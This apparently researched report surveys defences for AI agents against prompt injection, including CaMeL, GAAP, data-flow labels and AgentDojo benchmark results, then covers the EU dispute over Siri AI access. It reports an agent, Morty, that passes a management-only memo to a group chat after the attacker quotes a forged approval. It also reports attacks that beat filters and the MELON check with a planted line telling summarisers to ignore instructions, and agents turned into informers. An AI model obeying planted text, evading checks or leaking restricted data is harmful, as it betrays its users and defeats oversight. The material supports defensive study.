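In Lockdown Mode, the user has to book the table and send the invitations. An agent that does these jobs itself must be able to send information out, so the system needs a way to tell a proper message from a leak. One approach is to detect planted instructions before the model follows them. Another, data-flow tracking, labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, then checks the labels before every action, without trying to recognise an attack.

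### Defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers usually test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that such tests are misleading because real attackers can study a defence and adapt. They attacked 12 published defences, some meant to stop planted instructions and others jailbreaking. The defences included special wording in the prompt, extra training, separate models that filter text, and hidden tests meant to expose a manipulated model.

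In the automated attacks, a program proposed attack texts, scored the results and used the best texts to write the next batch. More than 500 people also joined an online competition to beat the defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although their developers had reported rates near zero for most of them.

Spotlighting, which Apple recommends, marks untrusted text. It let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Many successful attacks looked like ordinary office instructions. One cited a company policy that anyone who moved a meeting had to delete a tracking file. A filter strict enough to catch that would also block a lot of genuine mail.

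MELON, one of the hidden tests, runs the agent a second time and asks it only to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from planted text. The attackers got around this by adding a line that told any system summarising the text to ignore the planted instructions, so the agent didn't repeat the call in the second run. With this line added, the attack succeeded 95% of the time.

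Some of the automated attacks received feedback that a stranger sending an email would not have, such as a filter's confidence score. But people did well with much less information. In one subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human attacker succeeded in every case. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, but filters are a poor last line of defence for an agent with access to someone's whole inbox.

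### One model plans and another reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives text from outside. A quarantined model reads the outside text but cannot call tools. Ordinary code passes material between them under placeholder names. To summarise an email, the privileged model requests a summary of "variable 1" and then has the code show the result, "variable 2", to the user, without receiving the contents of either. Willison called his solution "pretty bad" because it would be complicated to build and awkward to use.

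It also had a security flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind identified in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the 2025 paper that introduced CaMeL. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some meeting notes. An instruction planted in the notes cannot add a new action, but it can make the model return the attacker's address, so the document goes to the attacker. This is the same kind of attack as Apple's example of a misdirected message.

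CaMeL keeps the two models and adds labels. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it handles a request:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. It does this without seeing any outside text, so a stranger cannot add a step.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line.
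3. When the program needs a fact from an email or a web page, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and requires an answer of a particular type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people who may receive it. A value derived from other values inherits their labels, so an address found in a stranger's email still counts as coming from the stranger.
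5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a policy is a Python function that examines the call and its inputs, then allows or denies it and gives a reason.

*PolicySniff* (2026) notes that CaMeL can ask the user to confirm a call that breaks the policy. For Bob's document, the policy might allow email only to addresses the user already trusts. The attacker's address would fail that check, however convincing the planted text was.

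Because CaMeL's plan is a program, each line of code can be given its own authority, as in Hardy's compiler. An ordinary agent has no separate lines of code to which authority could be assigned.

### The business dinner with labels

Green's dinner example shows what the labels add. Suppose the system treats the people in a conversation as the permitted readers of its messages, and treats the user's request to arrange a dinner as permission to tell the guests and the restaurant the date. One of the guests, here called Anna, has told the user in confidence about Mike's affair.

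| Data | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | The user's request | The user, the guests and the restaurant |
| Restaurant's name and description | Its web page | Anyone |
| Mike's allergy | Mike's message | The user and Mike |
| Mike's affair | Anna's message | The user and Anna |

If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, then a text made from *a* and *b* has the readers

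*R*(text) = *R*(*a*) ∩ *R*(*b*),

which means only the people who may read both. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives a natural rule for sending: a tool may send data out only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

The program puts the date and the restaurant's name in an invitation addressed to the guests. The guests may read the date and anyone may read the name, so the interpreter sends the invitation without requiring the user's approval.

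This time the program has the quarantined model write a friendlier invitation, using the restaurant's web page and the guests' recent messages. The page contains a planted instruction to repeat any private news, and the model adds a sentence about the affair. Because the model used Mike's and Anna's messages as input, the invitation carries the labels of both. Only the user may read both messages, so the interpreter blocks the program from sending the invitation to the guests.

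A list of approved recipients would have allowed both invitations, since they go to the same people. The interpreter can distinguish them because it checks only which data went into each one, not what the text says. It would therefore block the second invitation even if the model had ignored the planted instruction and written something harmless. A good plan avoids blocking harmless invitations by keeping private messages out of any step that writes to other people.

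The restaurant also needs to know about the allergy, but the labels allow only the user and Mike to read about it, so the interpreter stops the booking note and asks the user whether to send it. This prompt is better than most confirmation prompts because it appears only when data is about to reach someone new, and it can name the data and its source. The user still has to read the note, because if the quarantined model searched the whole inbox for allergies, a stranger's email could have made it return something else.

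The plan can reduce this risk by making the quarantined model choose from a fixed list of allergies, so that it can't return a sentence about an affair. Willison's original design allowed for such checked answers. The user could also mention the allergy in the original request. The allergy would then come from a trusted source, and some policies would let it through.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by CaMeL lead author Debenedetti and other researchers. It has 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, workplace chat and office settings. Pairing the tasks with planted instructions gives 629 attack cases.

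*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compared CaMeL's published results with its own tests of an unprotected agent that also used GPT-4o. Two later papers reran CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of the released code on the whole benchmark, while *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) used only the banking tasks.

| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed | Comparison | Successful attacks |
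|---|---|---|---|
| Published results with GPT-4o | 53.6% | 83.0% with no defence | None |
| SecureClaw's run | 29.9% | 60.8% with SecureClaw, a rival defence | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues' banking runs | 37.5% | 67% to 71% with CaMeL's policies off | 0 of 588 completed runs |

CaMeL blocked every attack in the table, while 57.7% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent. CaMeL makes the agent much less useful when there is no attack, but under attack it completed 54.5% of tasks, compared with 50.0% for the unprotected agent. CaMeL also costs more to run. In *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, in a full run of AgentDojo's tasks. CaMeL used 1.78 million input tokens and 1.01 million output tokens, compared with 1.09 million and 0.04 million for an unprotected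 agent. The comparison is rough because CaMeL ran on GPT-5 and the unprotected agent on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

The banking runs suggest that most of CaMeL's protection comes from its plan rather than its policies. Garby and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan written for the user's task. An attacker cannot make an agent send money if its program only summarises transactions. With the policies off, only five of 622 completed runs ended in a successful attack. Turning the policies on stopped those five but roughly halved the number of tasks completed.

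These were standard attacks, which are weak evidence of how the defense would fare against attackers who adapt, so the tradeoff may be less bad than it looks. In two of the five successful attacks, the plan alone did not protect the user, who had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly. The privileged model therefore wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, so a stranger who could edit the file could choose the agent's action.

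AgentDojo also can't show how strong CaMeL's guarantee is. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a second model to remove suspicious text from tool results. No attacks succeeded, and their agent still completed 74.1% of tasks. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. Nasr and colleagues, whose study shares five authors with the CaMeL paper, did not test this filter or CaMeL. But their results give good reason to expect such a filter to do worse against an attacker who adapts to it. Rewording the attack would not help an attacker add a step to CaMeL's plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads the attacker's text.

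CaMeL loses some usefulness because its planner has to write code for tool results it will never see, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a result and work out what it contains. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that developers have to document the format of each tool's output in advance, which it describes as a modest, one-time job.

Unexpected events are harder to plan for. If the restaurant has no table, the program can try the next restaurant, provided the planner included that branch. But if the restaurant replies that groups must choose their dishes a week ahead, the program probably has no step for that. CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which agents often have to respond to surprises.

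### Where the guarantee stops

Someone has to set the policies for who may read which data. *SPA* (2026) points out that CaMeL's security depends on the policy for each tool being correct and complete. If a developer mistakenly labels calendar entries as public, the interpreter won't stop them from leaking. People also disagree about what is private, and a user may want to share different things with different friends. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that he has trouble thinking through such policies himself.

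The policies also apply to one call at a time, so CaMeL offers no direct way to write a rule about a whole task, such as that every guest must eventually hear about a cancelled booking.

Stricter policies mean the user is asked to approve more exceptions, and CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users may start approving them out of habit. If they do, the labels offer little protection, because the user can override them.

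Tracking can establish that a claim came from a restaurant's web page, but not whether the claim is true. Garby and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay a bill according to a file, which an attacker has replaced with a different payment request. The user did ask the agent to read the file and make a payment, so the system can either refuse all payments based on files, which makes the task impossible, or allow them and sometimes pay the attacker. CaMeL's designers don't count this case among those the system is meant to prevent.

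The problem is worse for agents that operate a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write a program with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice that the agent has to close. When they put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Every step was in the plan, but the attacker had influenced which branch the program took.

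The system leaves out CaMeL's policies because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. Android faces the same difficulty with Gemini's taps. Comparing the picture on the screen with the page's underlying code, or asking a second model, did not reliably stop the attacks. The system kept at most 57% of a leading model's performance with five attempts at each task, and 28% with one attempt.

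Side channels can leak private data here too. If a program contacts a website only when Mike has an allergy, the visit itself reveals the allergy to the site's owner. For such cases, CaMeL has a strict mode in which anything the program does because of a private fact inherits that fact's label.

Garby and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL labels a variable when a line of the program changes it. If a program changes a variable only when a secret is false, an unchanged variable reveals that the secret is true but carries no label. They also found that CaMeL restarts a failed program from outside the part it tracks. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated runs can reveal the whole secret.

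These gaps weaken the claim of a guarantee more than they threaten the dinner example. An attacker can exploit them only if the program has the right structure, and the planner writes the program without reading the attacker's text. However, CaMeL trusts the user's request completely, and the user could paste a stranger's text into it.

Garby and colleagues also built an alternative and gave a computer-checked proof that its tracking rules are sound. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of the banking tasks, and across three models attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. It does better than CaMeL partly because its planner can mark a particular source as trusted in advance, such as the file with the bill. Both successful attacks replaced the contents of a file trusted in this way. Agents with tracking can therefore complete more tasks than they did in the CaMeL tests, but some of the improvement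 comes from trusting more sources.

### Asking about each disclosure

Stanley and colleagues designed GAAP, a system that guarantees less than CaMeL but relies on fewer trust assumptions. It guarantees only confidentiality, meaning that private data can go only to recipients the user has approved. A hijacked agent could still delete a file or book the wrong restaurant. But the confidentiality guarantee holds even if the model is malicious or the user's request contains planted text.

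GAAP starts with no policy and builds one from the user's answers. When the agent is about to send data to someone new, GAAP asks the user whether to allow it and saves the answer. It also logs what it has sent to whom. If an airline's website later returns a passport number that the agent entered there, GAAP labels the reply as containing that number. Apple's timer needed a similar lasting label, but for a stranger's instruction, which GAAP would not track because it tracks only private data.

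GAAP also avoids two of CaMeL's problems. The agent can look at some results and write a new plan, which inherits the labels of everything the agent saw. When the program reaches a choice that depends on private data, GAAP labels the results of every branch, including those the program does not take, which should close the gap that Garby and colleagues found.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Users must keep private details out of their requests and refer to them by name, such as "my date of birth". Someone must also correctly describe who receives data when the agent uses each tool. Sending an email, for instance, discloses its contents to both the recipient and the mail provider. Stanley and colleagues expect volunteers to write and check these descriptions in public.

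| Measure | Unprotected agent | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Attack types that obtained private data | 7 of 7, each on at least some tasks | None |
| Cost of running two benchmarks | $28.25 | $80.78 |
| Average time per task | 28 seconds | 188 seconds |

On AgentDojo, GAAP completed about as many tasks as the unprotected agent, but on AgentDyn it did 10% worse. The researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the results don't include tasks that would fail because a user refused. The delay may matter more to users than the price, since a three-minute wait is acceptable for planning a dinner but not for answering a text message.

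In a separate test of 100 tasks, GAAP asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 when it did not save earlier answers. Eighty of those tasks were variations on the other 20, so saving answers probably eliminated more questions than it would for a real person's errands.

Remembering answers also has a risk, because GAAP stores permission for a particular item to go to a particular recipient. If the item is the user's whole conversation with Mike, a remembered approval meant to tell the restaurant about the allergy would also let the agent send it anything else from that conversation without asking. Users can instead approve a single disclosure, but GAAP will then ask them again next time.

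*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a less burdensome system that labels agents, tools and databases instead of individual values, and blocks forbidden routes between them. It stopped every attack in the paper's benchmark tests and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. But such labels would work poorly for the dinner example, because both invitations go from the user's messages to the same email tool.

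### Boundaries in working applications

AgentDojo's tools are simulations, but in November Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *GreyZone*) released 46 attack scenarios in ten open-source applications, including an email assistant, a smart home and a trading agent. They built the scenarios to compare automated attack services and have so far reported two trial runs. The agent kept to the application's boundary in one run but not in the other. Two runs are too few to give a failure rate, but the details are useful.

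The first agent, Letta Code, writes software and had access to a secret key. An attack program posing as a colleague sent it ten messages asking for the key, giving different reasons such as comparing it with a stored copy or examining a failed login. The agent ran a harmless login test but never revealed the key.

The second run took place in Clawith, an office platform. An agent called Morty served a group chat, and a private agent called Meeseeks held a memo, marked for management only, about a planned acquisition. The attacker, an ordinary member of the group, could not contact Meeseeks, but Morty could. Morty refused the first request because the memo was restricted. In the fourth message, the attacker quoted a supposed approval from the project lead, and Morty accepted it without checking. After the fifth message, Morty got the bid limit, a contact and the deadline from Meeseeks and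 posted them to the group.

Morty was a confused deputy, and its first refusal shows that it understood the rule. Zhou and colleagues note that its request to Meeseeks left out who was asking and the earlier dispute over permission. With data-flow tracking, the memo's label would have stayed with the three facts when Meeseeks passed them on. The check before posting would have shown that the group's members were not permitted to read them, whatever Morty believed about the approval.

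Google has published research code for CaMeL, and Microsoft has done the same for FIDES, which tracks data in a similar way. This does not show that Gemini or Copilot uses the code. Apple does not mention a lasting label in its account of Siri AI's timer. If Copilot tracks data this way, the tracking did not stop the three leaks Cato's researchers reported to Microsoft in the summer of 2026.

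## Siri AI in the European Union: who may control access

Siri AI's confirmations, Android's list of approved apps and CaMeL's policies all depend on someone deciding what an assistant may access. On the iPhone, Apple decides, and its own assistant competes with those of other companies. The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits what a company in that position may do. Since June 2026, Apple and the European Commission, which enforces the DMA, have argued publicly over how the law applies to Siri AI.

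### What the law requires

The DMA applies to gatekeepers, which are large companies whose platforms other businesses need in order to reach users. The European Commission designates each platform separately. Apple's designated platforms include iOS, iPadOS, Safari and the App Store but not macOS, according to the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies access, free of charge, to the same hardware and software features that its own services use. If Siri can search a user's messages and act in other apps, a rival assistant must be able to do the same with the user's consent. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for a violation, or up to 20% for repeated violations.

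The article also lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant and other features, provided it justifies them. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) explains that the Commission read this narrowly in an earlier decision on how iPhones work with other companies' watches and headphones. It concluded that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as justifications but had settled on integrity alone. It also held that Apple could not restrict other companies solely on the ground that only Apple could be trusted, since nobody outside Apple could verify that judgement.

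An attacker can hijack an agent without damaging the operating system. In the hijacked dinner booking, iOS would work as designed while the user's conversations went to a stranger. On a strict reading, the integrity clause might not cover that harm.

Other laws fill part of the gap. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, points out that Article 8(1) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to obey privacy and cybersecurity law when they open their systems. Companies that make rival assistants must also comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. These laws hold companies responsible for mishandling data, but they do not add a check between when a model chooses an action and when that action is carried out.

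### How the dispute developed

Apple first proposed a technical solution in November 2025, according to a Financial Times report quoted by the technology writer Gruber (2026). The solution, which Apple later named the Trusted System Agent, would be a software layer between the data on a device and another company's model. It would let a rival assistant use personal information without full access to it. Gruber says Apple sent a team to Brussels that winter to ask whether such a system would comply with the law. In his account, the Commission told Apple to build the system first and said it would decide after hearing from competitors.

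On June 8, 2026, Apple announced that Siri AI would not launch on iPhones or iPads in the EU. It would also be unavailable on the Apple Watch, which relies on a paired iPhone. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argues that, under the Commission's interpretation of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), Apple would have to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access" to a user's device, allowing it to read and send messages, make purchases and act in any app without the user's continuing oversight. Apple had offered to launch Siri AI and introduce the Trusted System Agent gradually over 18 months.

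The Commission refused Apple's plan. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that nothing in the DMA prevented Apple from launching new products. He called the plan a request for an exemption, and said this was "not an option" because other AI agents would not have an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users (Euronews, 2026). The Commission also said in its published answers that an exemption would be illegal and might entrench Apple's position in a new market.

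Under the plan that both Apple and the Commission described, Siri AI would have had at least some access for about 18 months that its rivals lacked. Apple presented this as a phase-in, and the Commission treated it as permission to break the law until the phase-in ended.

Apple and the Commission also disagree about how much Apple had offered. A Commission official told the Financial Times that the Commission had received only a general concept, while Apple told reporters in June that its proposal was quite detailed. Gruber finds Apple more credible because it spoke on the record and the official did not. But the Commission had also spoken on the record in June, when it told Neowin, in *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU*, that Apple had not developed proposals for solutions that complied with the DMA. Both sides could be right if Apple's proposal was detailed but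 fell short of what the Commission thinks the law requires. By July, Apple had still not built the system and was waiting for assurances.

On June 30, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, spoke by video with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief. Both sides called the talk constructive, but Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, took the vague language to mean that they had agreed on very little. In October, Apple used milder wording than in June, saying it was working constructively with the EU on a way forward. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* cited a journalist's report that the mood was more optimistic than Apple's statement suggested. mobiFlip also guessed that Siri AI would arrive in spring 2027, which neither side has confirmed.

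A test version of iOS 27.3 then opened Siri AI to all app developers. This lets more apps work with Apple's assistant but does not give other assistants access to iOS, according to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*. In early December, Siri AI was still unavailable on iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches in the EU, and Actualidad iPhone's *Siri AI* reported that talks were continuing without a timetable.

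### Whether one set of checks could cover every assistant

Apple said its proposed Trusted System Agent would let other assistants safely use the same features and capabilities as Siri AI, which weakens its argument that opening the iPhone would remove essential protections. If Apple is right about the agent, the two sides disagree mainly about how soon rivals would get access and who would approve the design.

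Apple has not published the design, but its account of Siri AI's safeguards gives some idea of which ones iOS could also apply to a rival assistant.

| Safeguard for Siri AI | Could iOS apply it to a rival? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before a risky action | Yes | iOS can check the action whichever company's model chose it |
| Unlocking the phone first | Yes | The rule depends on the action, not on the model |
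| Limits on what the model reads | Partly | An intermediary could pass on only some data, but something has to select it |
| Web lookups through Apple | Probably not | A rival's servers have their own internet connection |
| Private Cloud Compute | Not on the rival's own servers | The rival would have to build comparable protection |

Apple's argument is therefore weak for actions but stronger for data. If a planted email hijacked a rival assistant, iOS could still ask the user before letting the assistant send a text message. But if the assistant had already copied the user's conversations to its maker's servers, it could send them to the attacker from there, and iOS could not stop it.

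An intermediary could reduce this risk by sharing less. In Green's dinner example, it could search the user's messages itself and tell the rival only that one guest can't eat Szechuan peppercorn, so the conversation about Mike's affair would stay on the phone. However, a model would have to find the relevant fact, so this filter would be probabilistic. If that model were Apple's, a rival could never be better than Apple at finding things in a user's messages, which is much of what a personal assistant is for. The Commission could reasonably ask whether that amounts to equal access.

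Apple could make the arrangement fairer by putting Siri AI behind the same intermediary. Siri's model would then also receive only selected facts, so a hijacked Siri would have less to leak. But Siri would probably be less useful, because its model could lack a relevant detail that the intermediary left out.

Apple also has a reasonable argument that giving more assistants access to a user's mail increases the risk of attack, because a planted email has to work on only one of them. But that does not show that Siri AI is safer than its competitors, and no independent test has shown it either.

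Rivals have reasons to distrust an intermediary that Apple controls. Apple has allowed other browser engines, the software that displays web pages, on iPhones in the EU since the DMA came into force. Shivam reports in *Why Mozilla wants EU to challenge Apple's iPhone browser restrictions* that Mozilla says Apple's conditions make this permission hard to use. Mozilla would have to release a separate version of Firefox, and existing users would have to move their bookmarks and passwords to it by hand. An intermediary for assistants could similarly comply with the law formally while making rival assistants too inconvenient to use.

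### What the release on Macs shows

People in the EU have been able to use Siri AI on Macs since September. The Commission has not designated macOS, so Apple could release Siri AI there without giving rivals equal access.

This suggests that Apple does not think Siri AI itself is too dangerous for Europeans or incompatible with EU privacy law. The obstacle on the iPhone is the duty to share access with rivals. This fits Apple's claim that rivals' access is the danger, but it also fits the suspicion that Apple wants to keep an advantage for its own assistant.

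The Mac also complicates Apple's position. Siri AI is available in the EU on Macs, where users can also give a rival's agent Full Disk Access. Apple could reply that the Mac shows the risks of allowing such access, and the dispute over Muse lends that argument some support. But even as Apple tightens the permission, it is leaving the final choice to the user. It has not explained in detail why a similar approach could not work on the iPhone while it builds something better.

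### The Commission's rules for Android

The Commission's decision on Android shows more concretely what it may expect of Apple. On July 16, 2026, it ordered Google to open 11 Android features to rival AI services. These include the two ways Gemini acts in other apps, by calling functions that developers have declared and by operating the screen.

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that users must consent to this access, and that apps choose which stored data and functions to share with assistants. For the five most sensitive features, including both ways of acting in apps, Google may also require rivals to meet objective standards of privacy, security and integrity. Google or an independent body would have four weeks to decide whether to certify that a rival meets them. Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if evidence points to severe and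 immediate harm. According to Bologa, the decision holds Google's own services to the same standards.

These rules are much stricter than the ones Apple described in June. But the Commission's April draft did not include certification, so Apple's complaint fit the Commission's public position at the time better than it fits these rules. Wolters Kluwer finds the change hard to reconcile with the earlier decision on Apple, since conditions such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" are largely about trust. It thinks the likelier explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than watches and headphones. If so, the Commission has accepted part of Apple's security argument in a case about Google.

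The decision still leaves some risks. Rivals need no certification for the other six features, one of which provides a continuous stream of data from the microphone, camera and screen. Bologa notes that users may understand why an assistant needs to listen to a conversation but still be unable to judge whether it will keep the recording secure. Users can also let an uncertified service use the sensitive features. Protection then depends on the user's attention, as it does on the Mac, and Google warns that scammers could exploit this.

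Google's timetable makes the Commission's refusal to give Apple 18 months harder to justify. Google has until August 1, 2027, more than a year after the decision, to open most of the features, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Gemini already uses these features and can keep using them in the meantime. The Commission can reply that Google must meet fixed dates set by a binding decision, whereas Apple wanted time for a system it had not built.

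The Commission reached the Android decision through specification proceedings, which take six months and set out the measures a gatekeeper must take, without imposing fines. It has completed two such proceedings on Apple's systems, but neither was about Siri AI. A third could give Apple much of the assurance it wants before it starts building, but Apple might not like the result. Gruber cannot see Apple ever agreeing to the terms imposed on Android, especially the requirement to let rival assistants run freely in the background. Google has appealed against the Android decision to the EU's General Court.

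### The platform owner as an adversary

An intermediary might protect users from rival assistants, but users would still have to trust the company that runs it. On his blog, Cryptography Engineering, Green accepts that systems such as Private Cloud Compute probably stop the server operator from reading what the model processes. He worries more about the company that designs the agent, because it can learn private facts from the questions the agent asks.

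Green imagines a company that sells advertising and runs a search engine. It cannot read the years of private conversations stored on people's phones, although advertisers would pay a lot for the information in them. The company then gives its users an agent that reads those conversations, works out what each person wants and sends queries to the company's search engine. The queries reveal what users want, so nobody at the company has to open a message. The company also writes the agent's instructions, so it can decide how much detail each query includes.

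A reader replied under Green's post that Siri AI has no access to the public internet and gets general knowledge from an index that Apple compiles in advance. But if every web lookup goes through Apple's own Search service, Apple both designs the assistant and receives its questions. There is no evidence that Apple has Siri include extra detail to learn more. Still, this restraint is a policy that Apple could change, whereas encryption can prevent a company from reading data even if it later wants to.

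Governments could also use an agent that reads everything and can send messages. Green points out that it could recognise evidence of terrorism, child abuse or tax fraud and report the user. Britain can already order companies to change their systems, which may affect devices in other countries. Apple is fighting the British government over its other encrypted services. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government but not by private companies, so a company could have its agents report suspected crimes to it, then pass the serious cases to the police. Apple proposed a similar system in 2021 to check users' photos for child abuse material.

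Green thinks that turning a helpful agent into an informer would mostly take a change to its prompt and perhaps some further training. He does not report that any company or government has done this. If one did, the controls that work against a stranger's email would offer little protection, because the platform owner writes the code that asks for confirmation or checks where data may go, and could exempt its own reports.

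Competition helps only in part. If Apple opened the iPhone to rival assistants, users who distrust Apple could switch, but the new assistant's maker could then learn just as much about them. Competition would also make it harder for a government to get reports from every iPhone, because it would have to pursue many assistant makers, some of them abroad, instead of giving one order to Apple. If every assistant had to go through Apple's intermediary, one order might again be enough.

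### What outsiders can check

Researchers can inspect Private Cloud Compute's published software, but they learn little from it about how the model behaves. Nobody can read a model's billions of numerical settings and rule out that training led it to put unnecessary detail into searches.

A model's written instructions are easier to examine than the effects of its training. Testers found the rule about links in an early version of Siri's system prompt, so they might also notice a crude instruction to report users. They would be much less likely to find a trained behavior that appeared only when the model received unusual input.

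Outsiders can also test what an assistant does. Bologa wants certifiers on Android to send each assistant a malicious invitation, check whether it will transfer data to an unapproved service, and withdraw its permission to read the calendar partway through a task. Gemini would face the same tests. A failure would reveal a real weakness, but a pass would show only that one version resisted those attacks. Companies can change an assistant after certification, so Bologa also wants it reassessed after updates.

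The wording of the rules affects what outsiders can test. Wolters Kluwer notes that the April draft required Google to provide specific programming interfaces for some features, which anyone could call and compare with the documentation. In several places, the final decision instead requires only a result and lets Google choose how to achieve it. Google must also supply a publishable version of its final report on each feature, but must do so for monthly and other progress reports only if the Commission asks.

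The public knows even less about the Trusted System Agent. A member of the public used the EU's rules on access to documents to request the Commission's correspondence with Apple and its records of their meetings (*DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI" and the "Trusted System Agent" architectural proposal*), but the Commission's competition department refused. So outsiders can't tell how detailed Apple's proposal was, or whether Siri AI would have had to go through the same intermediary as its rivals.
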